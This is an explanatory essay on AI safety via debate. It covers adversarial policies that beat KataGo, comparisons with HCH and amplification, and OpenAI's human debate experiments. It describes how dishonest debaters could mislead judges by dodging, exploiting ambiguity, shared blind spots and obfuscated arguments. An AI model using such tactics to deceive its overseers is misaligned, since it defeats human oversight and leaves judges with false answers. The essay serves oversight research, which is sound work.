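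Suppose a bridge is safe ($f=1$) only if its beams and foundations are both sound. Each is independently sound with probability 1/2, so the judge starts with a belief of 1/4 that the bridge is safe. In fact, both are sound. In a one-round debate, Alice reveals that the beams are sound, which raises the judge's belief to 1/2. Bob reveals the colour of the railings, which doesn't change it. If Alice answered 1 and Bob answered 1/2, Alice would score $0 - 1/2 = -1/2$. The best answer for both debaters is therefore 1/2, even though the truth is 1. With two rounds, Alice can reveal both facts, so the best answer is 1.

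A debate of *N* rounds is enough if the answer depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can reveal them all without help. With one round too few, the judge may learn nothing about the answer. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of *N* + 1 switches are on, and each switch is as likely to be on as off. The judge's belief stays at 1/2 until the last switch is known, and either debater can keep some hidden, so the best answer is 1/2 whatever the truth. If switches are usually off, each one revealed to be on flips the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other.

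Stalling can use up the rounds even when the honest side has a good case. Bob might point out that the inspector's licence had expired, which makes the inspection worthless unless Alice spends a turn showing that the inspector had renewed it. Kovařík and Carey build questions with many such problems, each unlikely in advance and each with an equally unlikely fix. In a harsher version, a single problem takes several turns to explain away. If Alice has ten turns and needs four for her main case, three problems that take three turns each are enough to defeat her.

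Debates go better when the features are independent pieces of evidence. Each piece multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever else the judge has heard, so each side presents its strongest pieces first. In the table below, strength is the number of times a piece doubles the odds, which start out even. In the first case, Alice has pieces of strength 3, 2, 1 and 1, and Bob has pieces of strength 2 and 1. In the second, Alice has ten pieces of strength 1, and Bob has one of strength 3.

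| Rounds | Belief in Alice's side, a few strong pieces | Belief in Alice's side, ten weak pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 33% |
| 4 | 94% | 67% |
| 10 | 94% | 99% |

A two-round debate favors the right answer in the first case and the wrong answer in the second. The error depends on the difference between what the two sides have left to say, so a short debate is biased against a conclusion that rests on many small pieces of evidence, as in the example of the historian's letter.

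A related result covers questions where each feature matters less than the one before. Suppose the first feature can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and so on, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. The reasoning in the paper's proof then gives an error of at most about 19 percent after 10 rounds and 0.6 percent after 55, even though infinitely many features remain partly or wholly hidden.

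Kovařík and Carey suggest checking a debate by swapping the order of the speakers. If this changes the result much, the debate probably doesn't track the truth well. The digit experiment fits this pattern. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 67.4 percent of games when going first and 81.5 percent when going second. With commitment, the gap was three percentage points. But a small gap doesn't prove that a debate tracks the truth. In the one-round bridge debate, the order makes no difference, and the answer is still wrong by 1/2.

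The model leaves out claims about anything larger than a single feature. Irving and colleagues built a website where people could play a game that includes such claims. Two players see a photo of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge but can say anything. Alice might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each claim limits what Bob can say next, until the two disagree about one pixel. In informal play, people who knew the game found it extremely difficult to lie, but Irving and colleagues left formal tests for later.

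### What self-play learns in Go

Irving and colleagues' main analogy for debate is the board game Go. A novice can't judge a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program. But the novice can ask another copy of AlphaZero for a reply, then for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends, and then count the score.

Two of the three conditions for trusting a single path hold automatically in Go. The rules always identify the winner correctly, and the value of the game tree is exactly the answer to the question. Go is therefore a good test of the third condition, that trained play is close enough to optimal.

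Go's full game tree is too large to search. The game has about 250 moves per turn and $10^{170}$ legal positions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). AlphaGo Zero, the program before AlphaZero, ran 1,600 simulations before each move, far fewer than the roughly 62,500 ways to play one move and one reply.

A neural network makes up for the lack of a full search. For any position, it gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses both to decide which continuations to examine, and normally finds better moves than the network would pick alone. Training then adjusts the network to imitate the search's moves and to predict who won. The improved network guides the next round of games, and the cycle repeats. *Learning to Play* adds that self-play creates its own curriculum, with examples that progress from easy to hard.

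The network thus learns to estimate the value of a position when both sides play perfectly, which is what a full search would compute. But it learns mostly from positions that its own games reach, and AlphaZero starts every game from the empty board. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes programs, including the strong, open-source KataGo, that start some games from other positions, which can make learning more efficient.

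Nobody knows the true value of most full-board Go positions, but exact solvers can prove the answers to some local problems. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 solved problems about whether a group of stones can survive. It also notes that ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program, often mishandled "ladders", a pattern that beginners learn.

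### A weak player that beats KataGo

Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested how far this holds for real programs by training an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict replies, but otherwise had to win by ordinary legal moves.

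Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's own training. It won 97.3 percent of games against the unpatched KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move, at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

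The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It wins against KataGo by getting it to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then capturing them. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90 percent of games without help from a computer.

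KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47 percent of its games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two of their own. They alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, and separately replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

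| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

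All five attacks in the table use some form of the ring. Another attack, which won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 512 steps, makes it give away two stones for no reason. The defences did help, since the newly trained attacker won only 4 percent of games when the nine-round program searched 4,096 steps. Defending against any fixed attack was easy, but the next variation usually beat the defence. Humans find the variations almost identical and about equally easy to stop.

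Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that only plays an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may rarely explore unusual positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding more efficient ways to produce attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the defences in the nine-round experiment.

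KataGo has since adopted transformers too. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but in ordinary play, not against an attacker.

In July 2026, the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). The result provides little evidence about hidden weaknesses. Shin had a two-stone head start worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin kept the second game simple and protected his lead.

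### How far the analogy reaches

Suppose two copies of KataGo play on from a position where a ring-shaped group is in danger. Both may wrongly evaluate the group as safe, so neither plays the capture and the wrong side wins. The game record would not reveal the mistake. Two copies of a debater could share a blind spot in the same way.

Matching debaters by strength doesn't solve this problem. Irving and colleagues want equal debaters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. But KataGo's adversary is much weaker than KataGo by any ordinary measure and still beats it. A debater with an excellent record against copies of itself may therefore be far from optimal against a liar with an unusual strategy.

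The comparison with Go understates debate's robustness in one respect. KataGo was frozen while its attacker learned, whereas in self-play a debater that loses to a new lie then trains on it. Fixed attacks were easy to defend against, which suggests that debaters could learn to refute a lie once it appeared in training. Lies that never appear in training would remain a danger, especially if a model discovered one only after training had ended.

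Debate may also have an advantage that Go lacks. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, an honest debater might win without playing near-perfectly. The Go results can't show whether this is true.

In another respect debate is harder than Go, because a liar can exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the opponent's. But a human judge might notice something that both debaters missed, as an amateur would notice the threatened ring, whereas the result in Go depends only on the score.

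## Comparing debate with a tree of humans who consult each other

The rules of Go determine which side should win, but no rules determine the right answer to a question such as where to go on vacation. To claim that debate finds the right answer, one therefore has to define it. One possible definition is the answer a person would give after thinking about the question for a very long time. Nobody can think for that long, as Irving pointed out in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), so a usable definition has to spread the thinking over many people or many small steps. HCH is one such definition, describing an imaginary tree of people whose answer could serve as a standard for debate to meet.

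### HCH and amplification on one question

In *Humans consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano imagines a person named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. When Hugh asks it something, he is in effect asking a copy of himself, who can ask further copies, and so on without end. The resulting tree of copies is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

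Barnes explained the idea to Filan with the vacation question. The traveller at the top passes subquestions to copies of herself. One copy looks up flight prices, another finds out which places have which climates, and a third checks the travel restrictions. The third might ask two more copies how long a new passport takes and whether there is a faster service. Their answers go back up the tree. The faster service takes two weeks, so the passport will arrive in time and Bali is possible. The traveller combines this with the answers about prices and climates, then chooses a vacation.

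If every copy asks three more, the tenth level below the traveller has 59,049 copies. Amplification, a training method that Christiano proposed, aims to get the tree's answers without the crowd:

1. Train a model to imitate a person who answers small questions alone.
2. Give the person this model. She splits a harder question into subquestions, passes them to the model and combines its answers.
3. Train a new model to imitate the person and the first model working together.
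4. Give the person the new model and repeat.

Each round adds a level to the tree that the model imitates, but the person never handles more than a few subquestions at a time. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that each level needs its own training run, so training can approach HCH but never reach it.

The reason to trust the tree's answer is that everyone in it is trying to give good answers, but this reasoning depends on how they split the questions. In an online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Christiano described a bad method in which each person asks two copies to solve the whole task, generates one random solution, and keeps the best of the three. A tree built this way only searches for whatever looks best to the person choosing. Christiano considered it as dangerous as training a model by reward alone.

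### One path through the same tree

Barnes described debate to Filan as another way to use this tree. Amplification trains a model to imitate every part of the tree, while a debate follows only one path down it. One debater defends the tree and the other looks for a flawed leaf.

Irving described to the Future of Life Institute how the two methods connect. Suppose the traveller's question splits into three subquestions and a model has answered each. If she trusts all three answers, she can combine them. Otherwise, a second debater can name the answer most likely to be false, and the debate can continue on that one alone. As in the bridge debate, if this path ends without reaching a false answer, that is evidence that the whole tree is correct, provided the second debater is strong.

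The prime-counting debate worked the same way, except that there, by arithmetic, a wrong total had to have a wrong part. The traveller could receive three correct subanswers and still combine them badly, for instance by giving the price of the flight far too much weight. The second debater must therefore be able to dispute how the subanswers were combined as well as the subanswers themselves.

Debate is also much easier to test with people. Barnes noted that an experiment on a tree with 30 nodes needs 30 participants, because nobody in the tree is supposed to know what the others know. A debate needs two debaters and a judge.

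### The approximate equivalence

Irving arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification. He told the Future of Life Institute that he worried splitting up questions might make a model inefficient enough that developers would prefer faster, less safe methods. He had also considered training one model to explain another's answers, then a third to explain the explanations, and so on with no clear end. AlphaGo's success suggested having the second model look for flaws in the answers and the third look for flaws in the second's criticisms, which turns the endless series of models into a zero-sum game between two players.

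In a section on the "approximate equivalence" of the two methods, the 2018 paper matches them with two definitions of PSPACE. Debate corresponds to the problems that a game of polynomial length can settle, and amplification to those that a recursion of polynomial depth can solve. A recursion is a procedure that answers a question by calling itself on subquestions.

The nine-leaf bridge example shows why the definitions agree. A person at the top of a tree could ask three copies whether claims a, b and c survive every reply. Each of those copies asks three more, who each give the verdict on one reply. From these nine verdicts, the three copies in the middle report 0, 1 and 0, and the person at the top takes the highest. This recursion uses 13 people to find the value that the debate found with two statements and one verdict. Any game can become a recursion, because a person can work out who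 wins by asking who wins after each possible move. A recursion can also become a game, in which Alice states the answers to all the subquestions and Bob disputes one of them.

Irving and colleagues therefore expect the two methods to have similar capabilities, at least in theory. They divide amplification into three modules to compare the methods in more detail. The Answerer answers questions, the Questioner produces subquestions, and the Checker combines the subanswers into an answer.

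| | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes answers | Answerer | One debater |
| Who decides what to examine next | Questioner, trained on subquestions written by humans | The other debater, trained to win |
| Who reaches the verdict | Checker, trained on human decisions | Judge, a human or a model of one |
| Usual training method | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
| What the feedback concerns | Each step | The whole game |

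The main mismatch, in the second row, is that amplification has one powerful system, the Answerer, and two modules that stand in for humans, while debate has two powerful systems and one stand-in, the judge. Irving and colleagues write that designers can adjust all these features. Designers could train the Questioner to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers, which would turn amplification into a contest. They could also train debaters partly on statements written by humans, which would move debate towards imitation.

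The methods also make similar assumptions about people. Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie in front of a human judge, while ordinary amplification assumes that lying is harder than *questioning* a lie when a human also has to think of the questions. The second assumption requires more of the human, and the next two comparisons both depend on this.

### Why two statements can replace ten levels

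In the vacation example, a debate of depth two is enough to find the best of a thousand destinations if the traveller can compare any two.

A tree of people has to work through the whole list of destinations. The person at the top asks one copy of themselves for the best destination in the first half and another for the best in the second half, then compares the two. Each copy does the same with its own half. A thousand destinations take ten levels of halving, and *n* destinations take about $\log_2 n$ levels. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that a person might split a question into two to ten parts. With ten parts, the thousand destinations still take three levels.

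Debate needs fewer levels because Bob can choose from a thousand replies at once, while the person in the tree can ask only a few subquestions. But Bob has to consider all the destinations himself, and he may miss the one he needs. Irving illustrated this risk with a debater who claims that there are no black swans and adds that the opponent could point to one if it existed. If there is a single black swan and the opponent is too weak to find it, the debater wins with a false claim after two statements.

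Irving and colleagues add that amplification can have the same advantage if designers train its Questioner as an opponent. The Questioner would then ask whether Bali is better than Alaska, and the Checker would need only that comparison.

The number of levels matters because current models can't sustain long arguments accurately. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that their accuracy decays within a few turns of arguing back and forth. Such models couldn't carry out a method that needs ten levels of argument, but they might manage one that needs two.

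Not every question allows a short debate, and averages normally require repeated halving. In the podcast, Irving suggested using random sampling to avoid this when debating the average height of the world's population. A debater claims an average, someone picks a person at random, and the debater's penalty is the squared difference between the claim and that person's height. In a population of two people, 1.5 and 1.7 metres tall, a claim of 1.6 has an average penalty of 0.01, while a claim of 1.7 has an average penalty of 0.02. The true average always has the lowest expected penalty, so the debater does best by stating it at once. Irving had no settled solution for vaguer kinds of statistical intuition, such as a feeling, based on years of weather records, that it will rain tomorrow.

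Bob's freedom to say anything also helps when people would never think of the right subquestion. Irving described a group of people who assess a job applicant whose name sounds Black. None of them wants to be racist, but bias affects their answers about the applicant's suitability at every level. Nobody asks whether the name is affecting the decision, so the tree never corrects the mistake. In a debate, an opponent can raise the possibility, so debate would give a better answer than HCH in this case.

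Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller place more hope in people who reason about their own reasoning. Such a person, when planning a vacation, would first ask how to choose one well. Someone who assessed job applicants this way might well remember to check for bias. Irving was less optimistic and thought it would be easier on human judges if a debater pointed out what they had missed. He expected that people would need a fair amount of training to split questions completely and reliably, and he wasn't confident that training could achieve this.

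### Errors that imitation never reaches

In the discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Christiano gave his own main argument for debate, which he dated to 2015. Amplification can train a model only on the subquestions that come up, and he argued that an error deep in the tree may never come up. A debater who gains from exposing the error can steer the argument towards it.

Suppose a tree has ten subquestions at each node and ten levels, and one of its ten billion leaves is wrong. A training process that follows random paths reaches that leaf once in ten billion tries on average, so a million tries have about one chance in 10,000 of finding it. In a debate, Bob can reach it by choosing the right branch ten times, if he knows where the error is. A model that generalises well may get the leaf right without having seen it, but nobody would have checked its answer.

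The argument assumes that the debater can tell which branch leads to the error. In Barnes's later experiments, human debaters made false arguments whose flaw neither side could find. Being able to choose which branch to follow doesn't help in such cases.

Christiano also had doubts about imitation, because copying an expert exactly is usually harder than doing the expert's task, and an approximate copy may miss the part that matters. For example, a robot that roughly copies the movements for picking up a glass may well fail to pick it up. He therefore expected amplification to use reinforcement learning as well. In that version, the model gives two answers to a question, and a person asks the model subquestions before choosing the better answer.

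This comes close to debate, but the incentives differ lower in the tree. Suppose a subquestion asks whether the traveller's passport will arrive in time. Under amplification, the model does best by giving the answer a person would prefer if the passport were the only question, while in a debate Alice does best by giving the answer that helps Alaska win. She can get away with a false answer only if Bob won't refute it, whereas the amplification model gains from one only if it fools the person. Christiano suggested combining the two by training models to predict who would win a debate on a particular subquestion.

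### Finding a decomposition and checking one

Whether debate matches HCH depends on what people can do with subquestions. *Factored cognition* is the idea that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small pieces that different people handle separately. Commenting on Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah stated the idea in two versions:

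- **Strong:** For any question, a human can either answer it correctly or split it into subquestions and combine their answers into the right one.
- **Weak:** For any question with a right answer, there is a tree of subquestions that supports the answer. A human can verify every leaf, and can verify each answer higher up if the answers below it are correct. The human also never approves a wrong answer on the basis of correct subanswers.

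The strong version requires the human to find the tree, while the weak version requires only that the tree exists and that the human can check its parts.

The 21-digit number $2^{67}-1$ is not prime, because it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Anyone with patience can check this by multiplying, but few people would know how to find the two factors. In a debate about whether the number is prime, a debater who has found them can win at once. The people in an HCH tree could also find them by trying every possible divisor up to the square root, which is about 12 billion. If each person split a range of candidates into ten parts, this would take 11 levels.

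Shah remarked that the weak version might imply the strong one, since people could search through all possible trees until they found one that worked. Whether this is right depends on how much computation the imaginary people are allowed to use, because most questions have far more possible arguments than the twelve billion divisors.

HCH as a standard relies on the strong version. So does amplification, because a human has to split the questions during training. Debate relies on the weak version and on debaters who are powerful enough to find the tree. In Shah's description, the honest debater states the answer if the judge can verify it directly. Otherwise, the debater gives the answers to the subquestions and claims that the main answer follows from them.

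Against this strategy, the opponent must dispute one of the subanswers or concede. Each dispute brings the debate one level closer to a leaf, where the judge rules for the honest debater. A first player who follows the strategy therefore always wins and has nothing to gain by lying. The argument assumes a debate of unlimited length. With a limit of *N* steps, it holds only if every question has a tree no deeper than *N*, which Shah thought was probably false.

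Demski pointed out that the opponent might refuse to dispute any subanswer. Suppose Alice says 2 + 2 is 4, because 2 − 1 is 1, 2 + 1 is 3, and 1 + 3 is 4. Bob says it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When Alice asks which of her steps is wrong, Bob says he doesn't know, but his argument shows there must be a mistake. He then asks which of his own steps is wrong. If Alice turns to his argument, he can keep producing similar steps until time runs out. Shah preferred rules that make each side dispute the other's claims. He also suggested exploring both arguments in parallel, which would double the work.

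Debate is therefore sure to agree with HCH on a question only if the humans can find a good way to split the question, the debaters find a tree that the judge can check, and the rules keep the argument inside that tree. If the debaters can find the tree but the humans can't, the two methods may disagree because debate is right and HCH is wrong. In that case, HCH is a poor standard for debate, even if it is a good one for amplification.

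### Demski's argument from defeaters

Demski doubted both that HCH is the right standard and that debate approximates it. One difficulty is that, to settle a question with an enormous tree, the judge must accept claims about huge computations unless the other debater disputes them. This is reasonable once the debaters are honest, but Demski did not want judges to treat answers as honest early in training, when many of them aren't.

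*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* offers a different argument for debate. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome would violate our values, someone could explain to us why. Demski applies this to proposals and calls such an explanation a *defeater*. An AI system rewarded for producing defeaters would also learn to produce convincing false ones against good proposals. Demski therefore also assumes that every bad argument, including every bad defeater, has a defeater. Training then aims to make it a losing strategy to use arguments that have defeaters.

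In Demski's example, someone finds $100 and asks what to do with it. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The second concedes.

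Each apparently decisive defeater earns its player one point and subtracts two from the opponent's score. Demski chose this scoring to discourage players from lying when they have nothing honest left to say. Suppose such a player lies, the debate ends immediately with probability *p*, and otherwise the opponent refutes the lie. If a refutation subtracted only one point, the lie would gain $1-(1-p)=p$ on average, which is always more than conceding would. When it subtracts two, the lie gains $1-2(1-p)=2p-1$ on average, which is negative as long as *p* is below one half.

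Shah pointed out that under this scoring, the first player may lie and the second may concede instead of refuting the lie, for fear of losing two points to a false reply. Demski agreed that this was "really bad" and admitted that the scoring helps only under odd assumptions, under which debate looks bound to fail anyway.

The argument also gives debate less computing power than the PSPACE theorem does. Demski's judge evaluates each claim on its merits, and the later rounds mostly expose manipulation. For example, a judge might be able to check the length of a delivery route but approve any route that the AI system calls "democratic". The opponent points out that the word is irrelevant, and the judge goes back to checking proposed solutions properly, which corresponds to NP.

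### Shah's tree and Plato's lunch

Shah tried to show that Demski's assumption leads back to the weak version of factored cognition. The procedure builds a tree for an answer A:

1. If the judge can evaluate A directly, A is a leaf.
2. If the opponent concedes, the tree has one leaf, which states that A has no defeater.
3. Otherwise, take the best defeater of A, call it B, and the best defeater of B, call it C. Apply the procedure again to show that C really does defeat B.

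In the kitten debate, A is the kitten, B is the possible move, and C is Sally's offer to take the kitten. The opponent concedes, so the last leaf is the claim that nothing defeats C.

The judge can't verify that leaf, because doing so would require knowing every possible objection. Shah replied that the leaf is true if both sides play optimally, and proposed a version of the hypothesis that counts such leaves as verified. Demski agreed that a judge with a perfectly trained debate system would in effect have this knowledge, but still didn't accept that every right answer would have such a tree.

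Demski's counterexample is the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose he had fish, but no surviving evidence shows it. "Fish" is then the right answer, but no argument of any length supports it. A record of who conceded and which objections failed is unrelated to what Plato ate.

Shah agreed that debate would not produce "fish". The honest answer is that nobody can know, or perhaps a guess based on the usual diet in ancient Greece, and an opponent who disagreed could not offer anything better. This standard is sensible for an AI system, which can't know about the lunch either, but it replaces the true answer with the best answer the evidence allows.

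Demski then gave a harder case, in which HCH is assumed to solve PSPACE problems. Under Demski's rules, the right answer to such a problem might still lose the debate, because its defender can't give a human enough reason to believe it. HCH would then reach by reasoning an answer that the debate missed. Shah conceded that the assumption about defeaters does not imply the weak version of factored cognition.

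Their remaining disagreement was about whether every honest argument has a convincing rebuttal. Shah held that at least some must have none, since otherwise nothing in the game would separate honesty from lying. Demski was reluctant to assume this and suspected that a clever enough opponent could find a convincing rebuttal to anything. Debate's supporters would then have to hope that false rebuttals are harder to find than true ones during training. Demski admitted that it would be difficult to gain confidence in this, and was somewhat less convinced by debate after the exchange.

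### Hubinger's combination of the two methods

Evan Hubinger's *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020) proposes training one model with both methods. Each debater is a copy of a team made up of a person and the current model. After each argument, the team decides whether the question has a sufficient answer, and the debate continues if it doesn't. At the end, the team decides which side's arguments were more helpful.

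The model then learns from three signals. It receives a reward when its side wins, as in debate, and a penalty for any difference between its answer and the team's, as in amplification. It is also penalised for catastrophic behaviour, which the team looks for using tools that inspect the model's internal workings. A designer can weight the reward and the imitation penalty differently, or maximise the reward while requiring a minimum standard of imitation.

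The procedure converges to HCH only if the designer makes it do so, either by reducing the weight of the debate reward to zero over the course of training or by making the team stop every debate after the first argument. Both methods leave pure imitation of the team, which approaches HCH if the imitation is good enough. If the designer instead phases out the imitation penalty, the procedure approaches ordinary debate. Hubinger hoped that the procedure would often find the right balance by itself, since the team would end a debate early whenever amplification had already produced a good answer. A commenter noted that a weak model might never accept an answer, so the debate might never end.

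Shah questioned whether the combination keeps the benefits of debate, because the people in the teams aren't trying to win. He gave the example of a model that advises a rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. To make the player's actual moves equally likely, the model has to recommend paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time. A model trained to imitate the player's balanced play would recommend each move a third of the time. The player would then play rock 44 percent of the time and paper only 22 percent, and an opponent could exploit this by playing paper. The reward and the imitation penalty therefore train the model toward different recommendations.

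Hubinger replied that the procedure should mostly end up as amplification, so the debate equilibrium need not be exactly the same. He also expected the model and the team to eventually become nearly identical, which would remove the conflict. This answers Shah's objection only for the end of training. Before then, the person's habits affect which arguments win, and neither the guarantee for optimal debaters nor the definition of HCH applies.

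## Human debates about physics and arguments with hidden flaws

The comparisons with HCH assumed that a strong debater can find the error in an opponent's tree. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI, which also included Irving, began testing this with people in the second half of 2019. The team reasoned that a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson will give lazy and incorrect ones, and that an AI system trained on lay ratings has the same incentive. Rules that get honest answers from human experts might also work on AI systems. If no such rules exist for human experts, AI systems with superhuman expertise will probably be hard to train this way too.

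### Ninety percent correct in ten minutes

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that amount, while the air weighs almost nothing. The team looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why.

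The debaters knew more physics than the judges. One debater, here called Bob, defended the right answer and was honest throughout. The other, Alice, defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They set the target this high because a small statistical edge would not show that honesty had the systematic advantage they wanted.

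At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, but the debates were unreliable even with smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a question. The team became convinced this format would never reach 90 percent.

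The main problem was that Alice could avoid discussing the weak part of her argument. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "the density varying" meant and asked an unrelated question. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered, and the debaters often repeated their most compelling points. Alice could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true statements within that framework. In all these cases, the debate failed to move down the argument tree to a claim small enough to check.

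Barnes explained to Filan that a cleverer judge would not have solved this. Someone who hears two physicists accuse each other of mistakes can't tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters know which one to pursue, so the team looked for rules that would use that knowledge.

### Four repairs to the path down the tree

The first fix made the debate's path through the tree of arguments explicit. In each round, both debaters simultaneously give an argument of two to four claims, then write objections to each other's arguments. Each may accept an objection or challenge it. The next round covers only one challenged objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Under these rules, a debater gains little by dodging a question, because the disputed claim becomes the only topic.

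This raised the problem of who should choose the branch. When the rules picked one of the two debaters at random to choose, Alice could keep returning to the same question, and the debate might never reach a claim that the judge understood. The team therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for each choice. Bob recovers these points by winning, because the branches he chooses lead to a real flaw, while Alice, who is attacking a sound argument, keeps losing points without finding one.

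The second repair dealt with arguments in which every claim is true but the overall impression is false. If Bob may only attack individual claims, he has nothing to attack. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes adding a question to every round about which answer is better given all the subanswers. Bob can choose this question as the next branch and so dispute how the subanswers were combined.

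The third repair addressed ambiguity, which became a serious problem once each round looked at a small piece of the argument without its context. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, Alice and Bob dispute how many primes there are up to 10. The right answer is four. Suppose Alice says five, because there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, only 7 is left. When Bob attacks the count of two, Alice says "between" includes 5, and when he attacks the addition, she says it doesn't. Debaters did the same with "the iceberg", which sometimes included the air bubble and sometimes didn't.

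To stop this, the rules save a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The team called this cross-examination. The copy of Alice doesn't know which branch the debate has taken, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If her copies always say that "between" excludes 5, Bob attacks the count. If they give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

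Nobody can copy a person, so the human debates used substitutes for copying. When a debater gave an unexpected answer about an earlier statement, the pair could go back to that statement and replay the debate from there. Another version brought in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Going back relied on the debaters' good faith, so it did not fully test how a determined liar would behave.

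The fourth repair concerned uncertain claims. Suppose 98 out of 100 claims of some kind are true. Bob correctly says each has a 98 percent chance of being true, while Alice says 99.99 percent. If the judge favours whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, Alice wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater by the logarithm of the ratio between the probability they gave the outcome and the probability their opponent gave it. Alice then gains $\ln(0.9999/0.98) \approx 0.02$ points each time the claim is true and loses $\ln(0.02/0.0001) \approx 5.3$ each time it is false. Over 100 claims she gains about 2 points and loses about 10.6. Debaters who maximise their expected score can therefore admit doubt at any point on the path without putting themselves at a disadvantage.

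### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also raises the theoretical limit on what debate can decide. A debate that consists only of its transcript can't go beyond PSPACE, because a program can search all possible transcripts while storing only one at a time. With cross-examination, the limit rises to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time.

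The gain comes from programs with a large memory. The halving trick behind the PSPACE theorem requires Alice to write down the memory's contents at each midpoint. If the memory is exponentially large, she can only describe it vaguely. There may be many ways to fill in the details that fit the first half of the run and many that fit the second, but none that fits both.

With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice saved at the start for any single bit of the memory at any moment of the run. The copy doesn't know where the debate has gone since, so its answers can't depend on which half is under dispute. This in effect commits Alice to an entire computation that nobody could write out. Bob is a copy of the same model, so he knows what she would answer and can use this to find the faulty step.

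Barnes and colleagues had some doubts about how this would work in training. A debater now gains by being unpredictable to one copy of itself while coordinating with others, and they suspected that such a game has no equilibrium. Like the PSPACE result, the NEXP result assumes debaters with unlimited computation, and this assumption turned out to matter more.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

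Barnes encountered this difficulty when she debated herself about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She was sure that without friction it must, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But a dishonest debater could use the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where.

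Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated argument problem. An obfuscated argument supports a conclusion that both debaters know to be false. It contains only a few flawed steps among many sound ones, and neither debater knows which steps are flawed, so Bob can say that there must be a mistake but can only guess where.

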